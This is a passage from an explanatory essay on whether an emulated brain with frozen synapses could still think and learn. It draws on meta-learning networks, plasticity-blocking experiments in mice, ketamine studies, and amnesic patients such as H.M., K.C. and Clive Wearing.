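which gives 0.67 for left and 0.40 for right. The statistician needs only four numbers to do this, the wins and tries for each side, and a network can represent them as a pattern of activity. If the next try on the right pays, F moves the activity to the pattern for two wins in four. The estimate for the right rises to 0.50, and the network becomes more willing to try that side again. The trained network may not keep an actual count, but its activity has to carry similar information.

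The network lost less by choosing the worse side than two well-known methods designed for such games, but more than the best possible method. When the researchers trained it without giving it information about its rewards, its choices were no better than chance. It also learned to exploit patterns in the games. For example, if a high chance of a payout on one side always meant a low chance on the other, it used a payout on the left to judge the right side too.

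Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) independently used the same division of labour in *RL²*. Slow training stores a way of learning in the weights, and the network's activity holds what it has learned in the present task. An emulated brain would begin with a lifetime of such training. A doctor who has met thousands of patients has presumably learned how to get to know a new one, and might still do so for the length of an appointment with every synapse frozen.

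This has two limits. When the researchers reset the activity at the start of each game, the network completely forgot the previous one. It also learned quickly only in games like those it had trained on. If they had given it chess, its activity could not have adapted usefully. A person with frozen synaptic strengths would probably be limited in a similar way, able to adjust quickly to familiar kinds of situation but likely to struggle to learn a new kind of skill.

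A deeper problem with the comparison to brains is that the network learned to play without relying on weight changes during a game, so it had to carry the information in its activity. A living brain has never had to do this because its synapses can change at any time, and it may use lasting changes even for tasks that activity could handle. The network therefore shows only that a brain *could* think without changing its synapses.

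### Blocking plasticity in mice

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain divides its learning in this way: slow changes in synapses train the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly through its activity. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested the idea in mice, focusing on a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps animals judge what their options are worth.

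The mice played a game much like the network's. They licked a left or right spout for water, and one spout was more likely to provide it. The better side could change every 60 to 80 trials without any signal, so a mouse had to keep track of its recent rewards. The mice improved at this over several weeks.

To block plasticity, the researchers gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a protein that blue light activates. The active protein inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need in order to strengthen, but leaves earlier strengthening intact. It stopped dendritic spines from enlarging in brain slices and also reduced the formation of new spines in the motor cortex of living mice, so its effect is closer to frozen strengths than to frozen wiring.

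Researchers blocked plasticity in five mice for three seconds after every choice, through 30 days of training. For the first five days the mice did about as well as five normal mice, but after that they learned more slowly and made less use of their recent rewards. The researchers then trained five other mice to expert level before blocking plasticity on alternate days. This made no detectable difference, and the mice switched sides as usual when the better side changed.

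So the mice needed plasticity in this part of the brain to learn how to play, but not to play well once they had learned. They still needed the area to be active. When the researchers silenced it before about 13% of choices, the mice largely ignored recent rewards and fell back on a habitual preference for one side.

The mice mostly recovered on the following trials. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex should have erased the record of recent rewards if that record had existed only as activity there. Other brain areas probably kept a copy, and short-term changes at synapses may have helped preserve it.

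This is the best evidence so far that an animal can go on learning from experience while lasting plasticity is blocked, but the brain was far from frozen. The rest of the brain could still change, and any of the areas that kept a record of the rewards could have stored it in their synapses. The drug-like protein blocks only plasticity that needs CaMKII, and Hattori and colleagues note that short-term plasticity could still have contributed. With five mice, they could also have missed a small effect.

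Hattori and colleagues also trained artificial networks on the same game. Wang's network used units with built-in memory, which real neurons lack, so the researchers used simpler units that could remember only by passing activity round the network. These networks still learned to follow the better side with their weights fixed for each session of 500 trials. More recently, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* reported something similar in rats searching for food that ran out and came back according to a rule. As the rats learned the rule, the patterns of activity in their prefrontal cortex came to include it, which changed how they learned from each reward.

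### Ketamine

Researchers can't block plasticity with light in human volunteers, but they can use ketamine as a rough substitute. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that blocks NMDA receptors, as does the drug given to rats that formed new place fields but didn't keep them overnight.

Small doses of ketamine affect people's memory in a similar way. Healthy volunteers who take it while awake can often repeat a list of words straight after hearing it, but remember fewer of them later. They are much better at recalling things they learned before taking the drug. If ketamine did nothing else, this would be good evidence that people can think with their synaptic strengths more or less frozen.

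But ketamine also disturbs thinking. Volunteers may feel detached from their bodies, lose the thread of what they are saying, or express odd ideas. They often do worse on tests that require working with information in their heads or changing strategy when the rules change. A frozen emulation that behaved like this would be a poor copy of the person.

Freezing a mind's synaptic strengths probably wouldn't have to confuse its thinking the way ketamine does. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which trigger lasting changes in synapses but also carry some of the current that keeps neurons firing, including the sustained firing of working memory. It blocks them on inhibitory neurons as well, which can make other neurons fire too much. These immediate changes in brain activity could explain the confused thinking even if the loss of plasticity contributes nothing.

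The abilities that ketamine spares are also weak evidence that a mind could think with its synaptic strengths frozen. At doses that leave a person awake, the drug blocks only some of the receptors, so many synapses may still be able to change. An emulation would allow a much cleaner experiment, because its operators could leave the receptors' currents unchanged and disable only the lasting changes in synaptic strength that normally follow, which no drug can do.

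### Hours of hard thought

None of these experiments involves the kind of thinking Tsvi had in mind. The mice made a simple choice every few seconds, and working-memory experiments usually have delays of seconds. To bring the question closer to human thought, a participant in the uploading dialogue imagined scanning a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and asked whether an emulation without synaptic plasticity would do as well as the student.

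The participant guessed it would, partly because a former medallist had seemed to describe solving problems by concentrating until the answer appeared. Another commenter agreed this was possible, arguing that most of the relevant learning happens in the months of practice before the exam. This fits the result in mice, which needed plasticity to become good at the game but not to play it.

An olympiad paper takes four and a half hours, though, and a student may spend an hour on an approach that fails and learn from it what a better one would need. She can write down the equations, but she may not write down why the approach failed or which ideas she has already dismissed. If her synapses could not change, she might try the same approach again without realising. An emulation with frozen synapses might therefore do well on problems that need one good idea and badly on those that need a long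 series of discoveries.

The second commenter was more pessimistic about research. They argued that an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten with frozen synapses would know a lot of string theory but couldn't write groundbreaking papers, because that requires building new knowledge on other new knowledge over weeks and months.

Language models have made this claim harder to defend in general. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work, so a deployed model retains what a user tells it only while the text remains available to it, which AI researchers often compare to anterograde amnesia. In 2023 the commenter cited GPT-4 as an example of what a system could do without permanent changes, and said it fell far short of human research. AI models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so some original research is evidently possible without changing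 the weights during the work. But a model can refer back to the exact words of a long argument, including its own abandoned attempts, and its training has prepared it to work with fixed weights. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, and a human brain has had no such preparation, so the success of language models does not show how long an emulated mathematician could keep working productively.

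Comparing two copies of the same emulation could answer the question. The operators would freeze the synaptic strengths in one copy, let them change normally in the other, and give both the same unfamiliar problem. If the copies did equally well for ten minutes and then the frozen one began to repeat itself, the result would show roughly how much of the original's thinking had depended on remembering the last ten minutes.

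## What can people do who form no new lasting memories?

People with severe anterograde amnesia can no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, but most can still talk, reason, tell jokes and use what they learned before the amnesia began. They can also learn some new skills. They usually cannot keep track of a day's events, and most of the well-known patients have depended on relatives or care staff. People with this condition are the nearest living equivalent to a mind with frozen synaptic strengths, although the undamaged parts of their brains can still change.

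### H.M.'s operation

The most studied amnesic patient was Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until he died in 2008. He had epilepsy from the age of 10, and by 27 his seizures were so bad that he could not work. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, which lie behind the temples, including much of the hippocampus on each side and most of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, call the operation "frankly experimental". Scoville tried it because drugs had failed and he had noticed that psychiatric patients had few seizures after similar surgery.

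H.M.'s seizures became less severe, but his memory loss was obvious straight away. He could not recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. He had also lost some memories from before the operation (retrograde amnesia). For example, he did not remember that a favourite uncle had died three years earlier.

The psychologist Brenda Milner tested H.M. and nine other patients who had undergone surgery in the same brain region. Every patient whose operation had damaged the hippocampus on both sides had impaired memory. A woman whose surgery had stopped short of the hippocampus had an excellent memory. These comparisons are the main reason neuroscientists came to think the hippocampus is necessary for forming new memories.

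Nobody knew exactly what Scoville had removed until after H.M.'s death, when Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues cut his frozen brain into 2,401 slices. *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain* (2014) reports that the damage extended about 5.5 centimetres on the left and 4.4 on the right, less than Scoville's estimate of 8 centimetres back from the tip of each temporal lobe. About 2 cubic centimetres of hippocampus remained on each side, and its cells looked healthy.

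This surviving tissue was probably of little use for memory. Most information from the rest of the cortex reaches the hippocampus through a neighbouring area, the entorhinal cortex, and only about 2% of that area remained on one side of H.M.'s brain and 6% on the other. Annese and colleagues argue that losing this connection harmed his memory more than losing the front of the hippocampus did.

H.M.'s brain had other damage too. His left frontal lobe had a small scar, which Scoville may have caused when he lifted the lobe to reach the tissue beneath. His cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, had shrunk, probably because of decades of epilepsy drugs. H.M. is therefore an imperfect example of what happens when someone loses only the ability to store memories.

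### Intelligence without memory

H.M.'s intelligence did not fall after the operation. His IQ was 104 shortly before it, 112 two years later and 118 in 1962, according to *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968). The improvement probably came from having fewer seizures, since before the operation he sometimes had 12 minor attacks during a two-hour test. But in 1962 he scored 64 on a memory scale with an average of 100. The gap between the two scores lasted, and his IQ was still 112 in his early seventies.

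Scoville also operated on D.C., a 47-year-old doctor with schizophrenia, who had a similar memory impairment afterwards. His IQ was 122, but his memory score was 70. D.C. could describe his medical training in minute detail. But he told Milner that he had arrived at the hospital the night before, although he had been there for six weeks. Half an hour after drawing a dog and an elephant, he did not recognise the drawings as his.

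One of H.M.'s best results was on a test of flexible thinking. The person has to work out from the examiner's responses whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. After ten correct cards in a row, the rule changes without warning. In 1962 H.M. worked out all six rules in the series within 84 cards. He made unusually few mistakes of the most common kind, which is to keep using a rule that has stopped working. Milner and colleagues suggest that his amnesia helped, because he quickly forgot the old rule.

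After the card test, H.M. thought he had used the same rule throughout. He had changed his approach whenever the evidence required it, but he did not remember doing so. A person can adapt this way only when the last few cards contain all the information needed.

H.M. was also quick at recognising faces in patches of black and white. He identified 40 out of 44 in under seven minutes, while eight men of about his age averaged 36 in nearly ten minutes. But he did badly on a puzzle that involved finding a shape hidden among overlapping lines. The researchers wondered whether holding one shape in mind while he analysed another was too much for his short-term memory. However, he was slow at all pencil-and-paper tests, and the difficulty may have begun before his operation.

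In conversation he spoke clearly, had a good vocabulary and understood jokes that depended on a double meaning. Researchers have since disagreed about how normal his language was, though nobody disputes that he could hold an ordinary conversation. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* argues that he had deficits, and compares him with volunteers matched for age, schooling, type of work and IQ. Others have found his vocabulary and grammar normal for someone of his background.

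### How long he could hold on to something

H.M. could remember a three-digit number for several minutes if nobody distracted him. He once kept 584 in mind for about 15 minutes by repeatedly working through sums that led back to its digits. As soon as his attention shifted, he forgot both the number and that anyone had asked him to remember one.

How long H.M. could retain new information depended much more on distraction than on time, so the single limit of about 30 seconds given in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* is misleading. In one test, Milner showed him photographs of 12 faces and asked him 90 seconds later to pick them out from 25, and he did poorly. When she repeated the test a few days later and gave him another task during the delay, he did no better than chance.

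Distraction is a serious problem in everyday life because it happens so often. Someone who can hold one thought for ten minutes in a quiet room may lose it when the telephone rings. But H.M. could follow a set of instructions for the length of a test session, so he could manage some tasks that lasted longer than a minute.

### What H.M. could learn

Milner discovered that H.M. could learn a physical skill without remembering that he had practised it. She asked him to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while he could see his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. People find this hard at first because the mirror reverses their movements. Over three days of practice H.M. became faster and made fewer mistakes, and his improvement carried over from one day to the next. Later tests showed that he could keep the skill for almost a year.

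This result helped establish the distinction between declarative memory, which a person can state, and procedural memory, which shows in how well they perform a task. H.M. had lost most of his ability to form new declarative memories but kept much of his ability to form procedural ones.

H.M. had extreme difficulty stating new facts. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which John Gabrieli and others tried to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Seven healthy volunteers needed an average of 7.3 trials to learn the meanings. H.M. had learned none when the researchers stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335.

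Researchers used mazes to study H.M.'s slow learning in more detail. Milner first gave him one with 28 choices, which he had to trace by moving a pen between metal bolts. Healthy people of similar age and intelligence learned the route in fewer than 25 attempts, but H.M. made no progress in 215. The researchers later covered most of the maze, leaving a route with only eight choices, and he showed little sign of learning it in 125 attempts.

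They then shortened the route again, until he could easily hold all of it in mind at once. This time he learned it, after 155 attempts. He still remembered much of it six days later, although he made some mistakes on every retest. But his practice on the shorter maze did not help him at all when the researchers went back to the eight-choice maze, which began in the same place.

H.M. could also learn to recognise pictures. The researchers showed him sketchy drawings of 20 objects, followed by more and more complete versions until he had named them all. He made 21 errors. An hour later he did not remember the test, but he made only 11 errors when he took it again. Healthy men improved more, from an average of 25.5 errors to 3.6, probably in part because they could remember the objects' names and use them as guesses.

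With enough repetition he even learned some facts. In 1966 he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved to five years after the operation. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy's head on a coin and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, but could not name the killer or the next president. Later studies with crossword puzzles suggested that he learned a new fact more easily if he could connect it to something he had known before 1953.

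Most researchers think other parts of his brain learned these things slowly, without much help from the hippocampus. Duff and colleagues point out that amnesic people learn facts far more slowly than healthy people, and that what they learn is often rigid. They may answer a question correctly in the wording they practised but fail when someone rewords it. Trainers can reduce this problem by varying the practice.

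### Daily life

H.M. lived with his parents, and his mother looked after him. Ten months after the family moved to another house on the same street, he still could not remember the new address. He had to ask where the lawnmower was even if he had used it the day before. He read the same magazines again and again without finding them familiar. Half an hour after a meal with Milner, he could not name any of the food or remember having eaten.

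He was polite and often apologised for forgetting people's names. When he stayed at a research centre in Boston in 1966, he rang for the night nurse on three nights to ask, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there. He told the researchers, "Every day is alone in itself." They thought even this overstated how much he remembered, because many events faded for him long before the day was over.

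The journey to Boston showed that he could reason well from very little information, even about events he had forgotten. His mother was in hospital, and he had visited her that morning with his father. He did not remember the visit, but he felt uneasy and wondered whether something was wrong with one of his parents. When the researchers asked who had packed his suitcase, he said it seemed to have been his mother, but that if she was ill it could have been his father. By the next day the worry had gone, and he said his mother must have packed because she always did.

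H.M. did notice some lasting changes in his life. Two months after his father died in December 1967, he seemed dimly aware of the death, perhaps because his father's absence reminded him every day. He had also become very angry when an uncle took some guns that H.M. had owned for years. He did not understand why they were missing, and he calmed down when his family put them back in his room.

H.M.'s family saw no change in his personality, and Wickelgren (1968) found no obvious change either. But he rarely said he was hungry, did not complain about electric shocks that other people found painful, and seldom started things on his own. Annese and colleagues suggest that these traits may come from the loss of the amygdala and the front of the hippocampus. His calm acceptance of his situation may therefore have been partly a result of this damage rather than a normal reaction to amnesia.

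Later tests showed that his childhood memories were only partly intact, contrary to the early reports. He knew many facts about his early life, such as where his father came from and where the family had gone on holiday. But when a researcher asked him for a particular memory of his mother, he could not describe a single event. It is hard to tell how much of this loss the operation caused and how much came from decades without new lasting memories to connect with the old ones.

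### K.C. and Clive Wearing

The Canadian patient K.C. lost even more of his personal past. He injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was about 30. Afterwards he could not relive any event from his life or imagine one in his future. According to Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, he still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself. His language, reasoning and working memory were intact. He scored 88 on one IQ test and 99 on a later one.

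Before the accident, K.C. was outgoing and liked taking risks, but afterwards he became reserved and seldom began a conversation. He remained friendly and polite, and he could judge what other people were thinking and feeling as well as anyone.

K.C.'s amnesia may have contributed to this change, since someone who cannot remember yesterday has less to talk about, but he also had damage in many parts of his brain. Amnesia does not always make a person withdrawn. Another patient in the same study, D.A., developed severe amnesia after a brain infection in 1993 but stayed warm and sociable, and often joked about his forgetfulness.

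Clive Wearing, a British musician and expert on early music, had a much shorter span than either of them. In 1985, at 46, he caught a viral infection that destroyed the hippocampus on both sides and damaged other areas, including part of the frontal lobes. Afterwards he could usually remember new experiences for about 7 to 30 seconds.

Wearing felt that he was constantly waking up for the first time. For years he recorded each awakening and its time in a diary, and crossed out the earlier entries because he did not believe he had been conscious when he wrote them. In conversation, he kept returning to the same few subjects. Whenever his wife Deborah came back into the room, he greeted her as if they had been apart for years, even if she had only gone to make tea.

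Music let him escape this for a few minutes at a time. He could still read a score, play the piano and conduct a choir, although he forgot the performance soon after it ended. Music may have helped because each bar leads to the next, so he could tell from the notes where he was and what to do. A conversation provides far fewer of these cues.

H.M. and Wearing could no longer store memories of new events, but H.M. was mostly placid and Wearing was often in despair, at least in the early years. The difference may come from where their brains were damaged, how long each could keep the present in mind, or what they were like before. H.M.'s good temper is therefore not a reliable guide to how another person would feel in his position.

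### Knowing who they are

People with amnesia can know what sort of person they are without remembering anything they have done. The psychologist Endel Tulving tested this by asking K.C. how well various adjectives described him. K.C. gave similar answers on two occasions, and they agreed fairly well with his mother's description of him. His answers matched his personality after the accident better than his personality before it.

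This is surprising because K.C. could not remember any occasion when he had behaved quietly. He seems to have gradually learned a summary of his new personality without storing the events behind it. A student with temporary amnesia after a head injury could also describe her character accurately, but she may have been relying on what she knew before the injury, so K.C.'s case is better evidence that self-knowledge can be updated.

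Other beliefs about the self can stay out of date for years. At 19, a patient known as GA had surgery to remove a cyst, and the surgeon cut part of the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to other brain areas. Seven years later he still usually said he was 18 or 19, as Moore and Turnbull (2022) report in *Like a rolling stone*.

How much GA seemed to know about his own life depended a good deal on who was asking and how long they were prepared to talk. His mother died soon after the operation. The service that cared for him reported that he went to the funeral but did not remember it and did not know she was dead. In psychotherapy, though, he said he knew she had gone but was unsure of the year. He said he did not have this in mind when he woke up each morning, and still felt like asking her whether she wanted a cup of tea.

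### Choosing for the future

K.C. could make sensible choices about a future he could not imagine. In 2012 researchers asked him to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Most people will wait for a larger sum, but they want more the longer they have to wait. K.C. did the same, and his choices were as consistent as those of healthy people. Yet he could not picture himself spending the money or explain why he chose to wait.

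Making this kind of choice is easier than carrying out a real plan, because the sums and delays were all in front of him and he needed only his general knowledge of money and time. If he had really chosen to wait six months for a payment, someone else would probably have had to remind him to collect it.

GA reasoned about something that mattered more to him. He spent one night a week at his father's house and wanted to stay for two. He told his therapist that he had asked before and been told no. He was afraid that if he kept asking and became upset, he might not be allowed home at all, though nobody had threatened this. He could think about the consequences of his actions and restrain himself because of them.

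Others have clear wishes but struggle to act on them. *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient* (Moore, Salas and colleagues, 2017) describes JL, who had a master's degree and a professional job before a lack of oxygen damaged his brain. He wanted to leave his residential home and live independently, and he was angry that staff would not let him go for a walk alone. But he did not keep returning to the problem or look for ways to solve it. The researchers think his difficulty in accepting help also went back to his early life, so amnesia may be only part of the explanation.

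### Friends and family

Amnesic people often keep the close relationships they had before but may find it hard to make new ones. Davidson and colleagues studied this with a standard questionnaire about the people someone discusses important matters with. K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife answered for them, and 20 healthy men of similar age answered for themselves.

K.C. had five close relationships and D.A. had six. The healthy men averaged 9.7, with a range of 2 to 22, so both patients were within the normal range. But about 80% of the patients' close relationships were with immediate family, compared with 49% of the healthy men's. K.C. had not made a close friend in the three decades since his accident, while the healthy men had made about five in the same period. D.A. had made only one in two decades, while the healthy men had made about three.

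With only two patients, these differences in new friendships were not statistically significant, and some of the healthy men had made no new friends either. The difference in social activity was clearer. Both patients had the lowest possible score for visiting neighbours, volunteering and going to meetings or religious services. They still went out each week to activities for people with brain injuries, where K.C. swam and played pool and D.A. played poker.

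A third patient, H.C., was 23 and engaged to be married. She had seven close relationships, about as many as other women her age. But her brain damage probably dates from the first week of her life, and she can learn facts normally. She finished high school and a year of college, and she uses her phone to organise her social life. Her case suggests that people can form close relationships without remembering the details of time spent together, but not that they can do so without forming any lasting memories.

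Some evidence suggests that even severely amnesic people can get to know someone new. JL saw the same therapist weekly for 72 sessions. At first he did not remember the therapist's name, the way to the room or the previous meeting, though he often brought up the same sports they had discussed the week before. Over time he became more willing to talk about himself, and the two developed a working relationship. GA also developed a working relationship with a therapist, over 56 sessions.

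Moore and Turnbull think these patients developed feelings about the therapist without remembering why. Earlier experiments support this by showing that amnesic people can learn to prefer someone who has treated them well. But the therapist wrote the case reports himself, and he remembered every session. Some of the growing ease between him and the patients may have come from his getting better at talking to JL and GA.

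The relationships also took patience. In one session GA told the same story about a rich schoolmate three times. Friends aren't paid to listen, so they may visit less often. Amnesic people may also forget that someone has died and ask after them. Family members are more likely to put up with this, which could explain why family is such a large part of K.C.'s and D.A.'s lives.

### Work

Most of the patients in these studies did not return to their old jobs. D.A. had to give up his profession even though his IQ was 117 and his reasoning was intact. He later volunteered at a school, and K.C. volunteered at a library, but both eventually stopped. JL spent much of his day listening to music and doing jigsaws. Intelligence and old knowledge were evidently not enough to keep them in skilled work.

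After his father died, H.M. spent weekdays doing very simple work at a state rehabilitation centre, in a programme designed for people with severe intellectual disabilities. One of his tasks was to mount cigarette lighters on cardboard for display. Someone drove him there and back, staff organised the work, and his mother looked after him at home. After six months he could not describe the place, the job or the route.

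The job used almost none of his intelligence, but it suited his memory because he could see from the half-finished display what to do next. He might have managed something harder, since he sometimes retained instructions. During one test, for example, he closed his eyes because researchers had told him to do so for other tests earlier that day. Nobody seems to have trained him for a more demanding job, so the work he was offered doesn't show the most he could have done.

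Elizabeth Glisky and Daniel Schacter showed in the 1980s that an amnesic person could learn a real office job. They had already helped develop a method called vanishing cues, in which the learner first sees most of the answer, then fewer letters each time. If the learner makes a mistake, the letters come back. This is meant to prevent errors, because an amnesic person may learn a wrong answer by repeating it and cannot remember that it was wrong. Duff and colleagues report that four people with severe amnesia learned some computer terms this way.

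Glisky and Schacter then trained a woman known as H.D., who had become amnesic after a brain infection, to enter data from company documents into a computer. They divided the job into small steps, taught each step directly, and had her practise on a copy of the task in the laboratory. When she moved to the office, she worked about as quickly and accurately as experienced employees. They later taught her a more complicated set of data-entry tasks.

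Her training transferred from the laboratory to the office, but the researchers had made the two as similar as possible, and she had not gained a general ability to learn office work. In related experiments, amnesic people who had learned computer terms often struggled when someone reworded the definitions. If the company had changed its forms, H.D. would probably have needed more training, while an experienced colleague might have needed only a short explanation.

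The time needed for training also affects how useful such a worker is. Teaching someone a job for weeks makes sense if the job will stay the same for years, but much less sense if it changes every month or if the hardest part is dealing with something new. H.D. succeeded because her trainers could work out in advance nearly everything she would have to do.

A patient called Angie did far more. She had a head injury in 1985 and was about 50 when Melissa Duff and other researchers described her in 2008. Her IQ was 126, but she scored 49 on a general memory scale where the average is 100, which is lower than H.M.'s score on the scale he took. Even so, she managed a career and a family. Davidson and colleagues report that she formed several new close relationships after her injury, including a new marriage, which surprised them because the patients they knew were so different.

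Angie's insight into her condition seems to have been one of the main things that helped her. She knew what she would forget and what she could still rely on, so she could arrange her life accordingly. JL, in contrast, knew that he did not retain information but did not know why, and said it did not bother him. High intelligence probably helped Angie too. Her case was not a training experiment, so nobody measured how well her learning carried over from one situation to another.

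Angie had a responsible job despite severe amnesia, but her case does not show that most amnesic people could. Researchers have published many hundreds of cases of profound amnesia, according to Moore and Turnbull, but only a few describe work or relationships in detail. Researchers tend to choose patients whose memory loss is unusually pure, like H.M., or whose lives are surprising, like Angie. An amnesic person who left an office job after a month because colleagues had to keep repeating instructions would be less likely to appear in a journal, so an employer cannot judge from the published cases how often an amnesic person would succeed in a job.

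## How well does amnesia predict a frozen emulation?

The comparison between H.M. and a frozen emulation goes back to David Dalrymple, though only at second hand. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser of the dialogue recalled hearing Dalrymple say that an upload might resemble H.M., unable to form new memories because nobody had worked out how to simulate synaptic plasticity. Dalrymple's own comment there, on uploads that cannot form memories, does not mention H.M. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports that Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome also talked about a possible distinction between memories from before and after an upload. This resembles the way H.M.'s operation divided his life.

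H.M.'s amnesia is a good predictor of how an emulation with frozen synaptic strengths would behave in a short conversation. It is less useful for predicting a whole week, because H.M. could learn things that the emulation could not, and because the emulation would still have the tissue his surgeon removed. If only the wiring is frozen but synaptic strengths can still change, his amnesia is hardly comparable, since the emulation could probably remember in the afternoon what happened that morning.

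### What H.M. could still learn

The surgery left most of H.M.'s brain able to change. He got better at mirror drawing from one day to the next, learned the layout of his house and was dimly aware that his father had died. Other amnesic people learn skills too. Researchers taught ten amnesic patients five skills, including how to press a series of buttons without looking. The patients improved about as fast as healthy people and still had the skills two months later.

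An emulation with frozen connection strengths would have none of those skills the next day, though it might adjust to a task within a session, as long as its activity could hold what it had learned. Nobody could train it for an office job the way Glisky and Schacter trained H.D.

A frozen emulation would also lack smaller traces of experience. Amnesic people who have recently seen a word are more likely to use it to complete a few given letters, even though they don't remember seeing it. In several experiments this effect, called priming, took up to two hours to wear off in both patients and healthy people. With frozen synaptic strengths, only short-term plasticity could produce priming, so it would probably fade within minutes. Amnesic people can also grow more comfortable with someone they don't remember meeting, as JL seems to have done with his therapist. The emulation would not grow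 more comfortable from one session to the next.

H.M.'s injury may have limited his skills as well as his memory for events. Schapiro (2019) tested patients with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage on a task that involves repeatedly typing a short sequence of keys. They learned it normally at first but did not improve overnight as healthy people do. An emulation with frozen wiring would still have its hippocampus and could still change its synapses, so it might learn skills better than H.M. did, if the overnight improvement does not depend on new spines.

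### Imagining a beach

An emulation's hippocampus would also keep working from moment to moment, whichever kind of freeze its builders chose. That could matter a good deal, because people with hippocampal damage sometimes struggle with tasks that don't seem to involve storing anything.

In 2007 Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues asked five people with this kind of amnesia to imagine simple scenes, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Four of them gave fragmented descriptions that contained much less than those of healthy people. One could imagine the sound of seagulls and the feel of the sand but could picture only blue. Davidson and colleagues report that K.C., who could not picture his own future, had lost nearly all of his hippocampus and the back of his thalamus on both sides, and also had damage elsewhere.

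Larry Squire and colleagues disputed the finding in 2010. They tested six patients, five with damage to the hippocampus and one with a much larger injury around it, and all six could imagine future events and recall the distant past normally. Squire's group therefore suspected that patients who cannot imagine things have damage beyond the hippocampus, and so have also lost the old memories from which people build new scenes. Hassabis's group thought that even a little surviving hippocampal tissue might be enough, which could explain why one of their five patients did well.

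A frozen emulation should be able to imagine the beach on either account, because it would have both the tissue and the old memories. It might still fail if a healthy hippocampus assembles scenes partly by quickly changing its synapses. Nobody has shown that this happens, though the treadmill experiments on mice suggest that hippocampal synapses may change fast enough.

Frozen connection strengths would make it harder to imagine a scene for longer periods, just as they would make a long exam harder. An emulated novelist who added a pier to an imagined beach at ten o'clock might not remember at eleven why the story needed one.

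### Four objects for four seconds

Amnesic people can also forget within seconds where things are. Yee, Hannula and colleagues (2014), in *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*, tested five people whose brains had been short of oxygen. All had severe memory problems but mostly normal scores on standard tests of working memory, such as repeating digits.

In the clearer of two experiments, each person looked at a picture of a room or other scene for 12 seconds. Partway through, the four objects that might move brightened so that nobody would overlook them. The picture disappeared for four seconds and then came back, and half the time one of the four had moved. The same objects appeared in eight different arrangements, so recognising them did not help.

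Healthy people correctly judged whether anything had moved 94% of the time and the patients 68%, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose a person either remembers the arrangement or guesses. The share of trials on which they remember is then

2 × score − 1

which comes to about 89% for the healthy people and 36% for the patients. Even when the patients rightly said that something had moved, they picked the correct object out of the four only 52% of the time. Healthy people managed 97%. A patient whose measured damage was confined to the hippocampus did about as badly as the others.

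Annette Jeneson, Squire and colleagues had earlier found, by contrast, that their patients were clearly worse than healthy people after a delay of 14 seconds but not after three. They concluded that the hippocampus matters only when a task is too much for working memory. Yee and colleagues reply that an on-screen question had identified the object that might move, so the patients could have repeated its position to themselves in words. The healthy people in that experiment also scored 97%, which would make a small difference hard to see. Both groups tested only a handful of patients. They disagree about how much the hippocampus contributes over a few seconds, and neither result shows what it does in that time.

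How well a frozen emulation would do depends on how the hippocampus normally holds the arrangement. If it holds it as a pattern of activity, an emulation with frozen synaptic strengths would do as well as a healthy person, because it would still have the tissue these patients lack. If the hippocampus instead quickly strengthens the connections between "hat" and "left-hand chair", the emulation might do as badly as the patients.

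A 1999 experiment on rats favours the first explanation. Robert Steele and Richard Morris moved a hidden platform in a pool each day, so the rats had to find it and then swim back to it. They gave some of the rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. If the second swim came 15 seconds after the first, the drugged rats returned as efficiently as normal ones, but after 20 minutes they did much worse. Rats with a damaged hippocampus usually do badly at this task even after the shortest delay. So, at least for a few seconds, the rats apparently needed the hippocampus itself more than its lasting plasticity.

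One platform in a familiar pool is easier to remember than four objects on a beach, and some kinds of synaptic strengthening don't need NMDA receptors. Still, the result suggests that after a four-second delay, an emulation with frozen synaptic strengths would notice that the hat had moved, but after 20 minutes it might not.

| | H.M. | Emulation with frozen wiring | Emulation with frozen strengths |
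|---|---|---|---|
| Old memories | Many facts, but few events in detail | Intact at first; new learning may slowly overwrite them | Intact for as long as it runs |
| New events | Usually gone once his attention moved | Probably last for hours or days; beyond that is uncertain | Gone within minutes |
| New skills | Slow to learn, but some lasted almost a year | Learnable, though practice may help less in the long run | Adjustments within a session only |
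| Working memory | Good for a few digits; similar patients lose track of where objects are | Normal | Probably normal for familiar things; new combinations are less certain |
| Imagination | Probably poor, judging by some similar patients | Normal | Probably normal for a brief scene |

The two emulation columns are predictions, and they assume an accurate scan and an accurate model of everything the builders left switched on.

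### Amnesia that lasts an afternoon

H.M. lived with amnesia for 55 years, but an emulation might run for only a few hours. Kopelman's *Disorders of memory* covers both persistent and transient amnesia, and one transient kind, transient global amnesia, is much closer to a short run. A person, usually between 50 and 70 and otherwise well, suddenly stops forming lasting memories. The attack typically ends after several hours, and almost always within a day.

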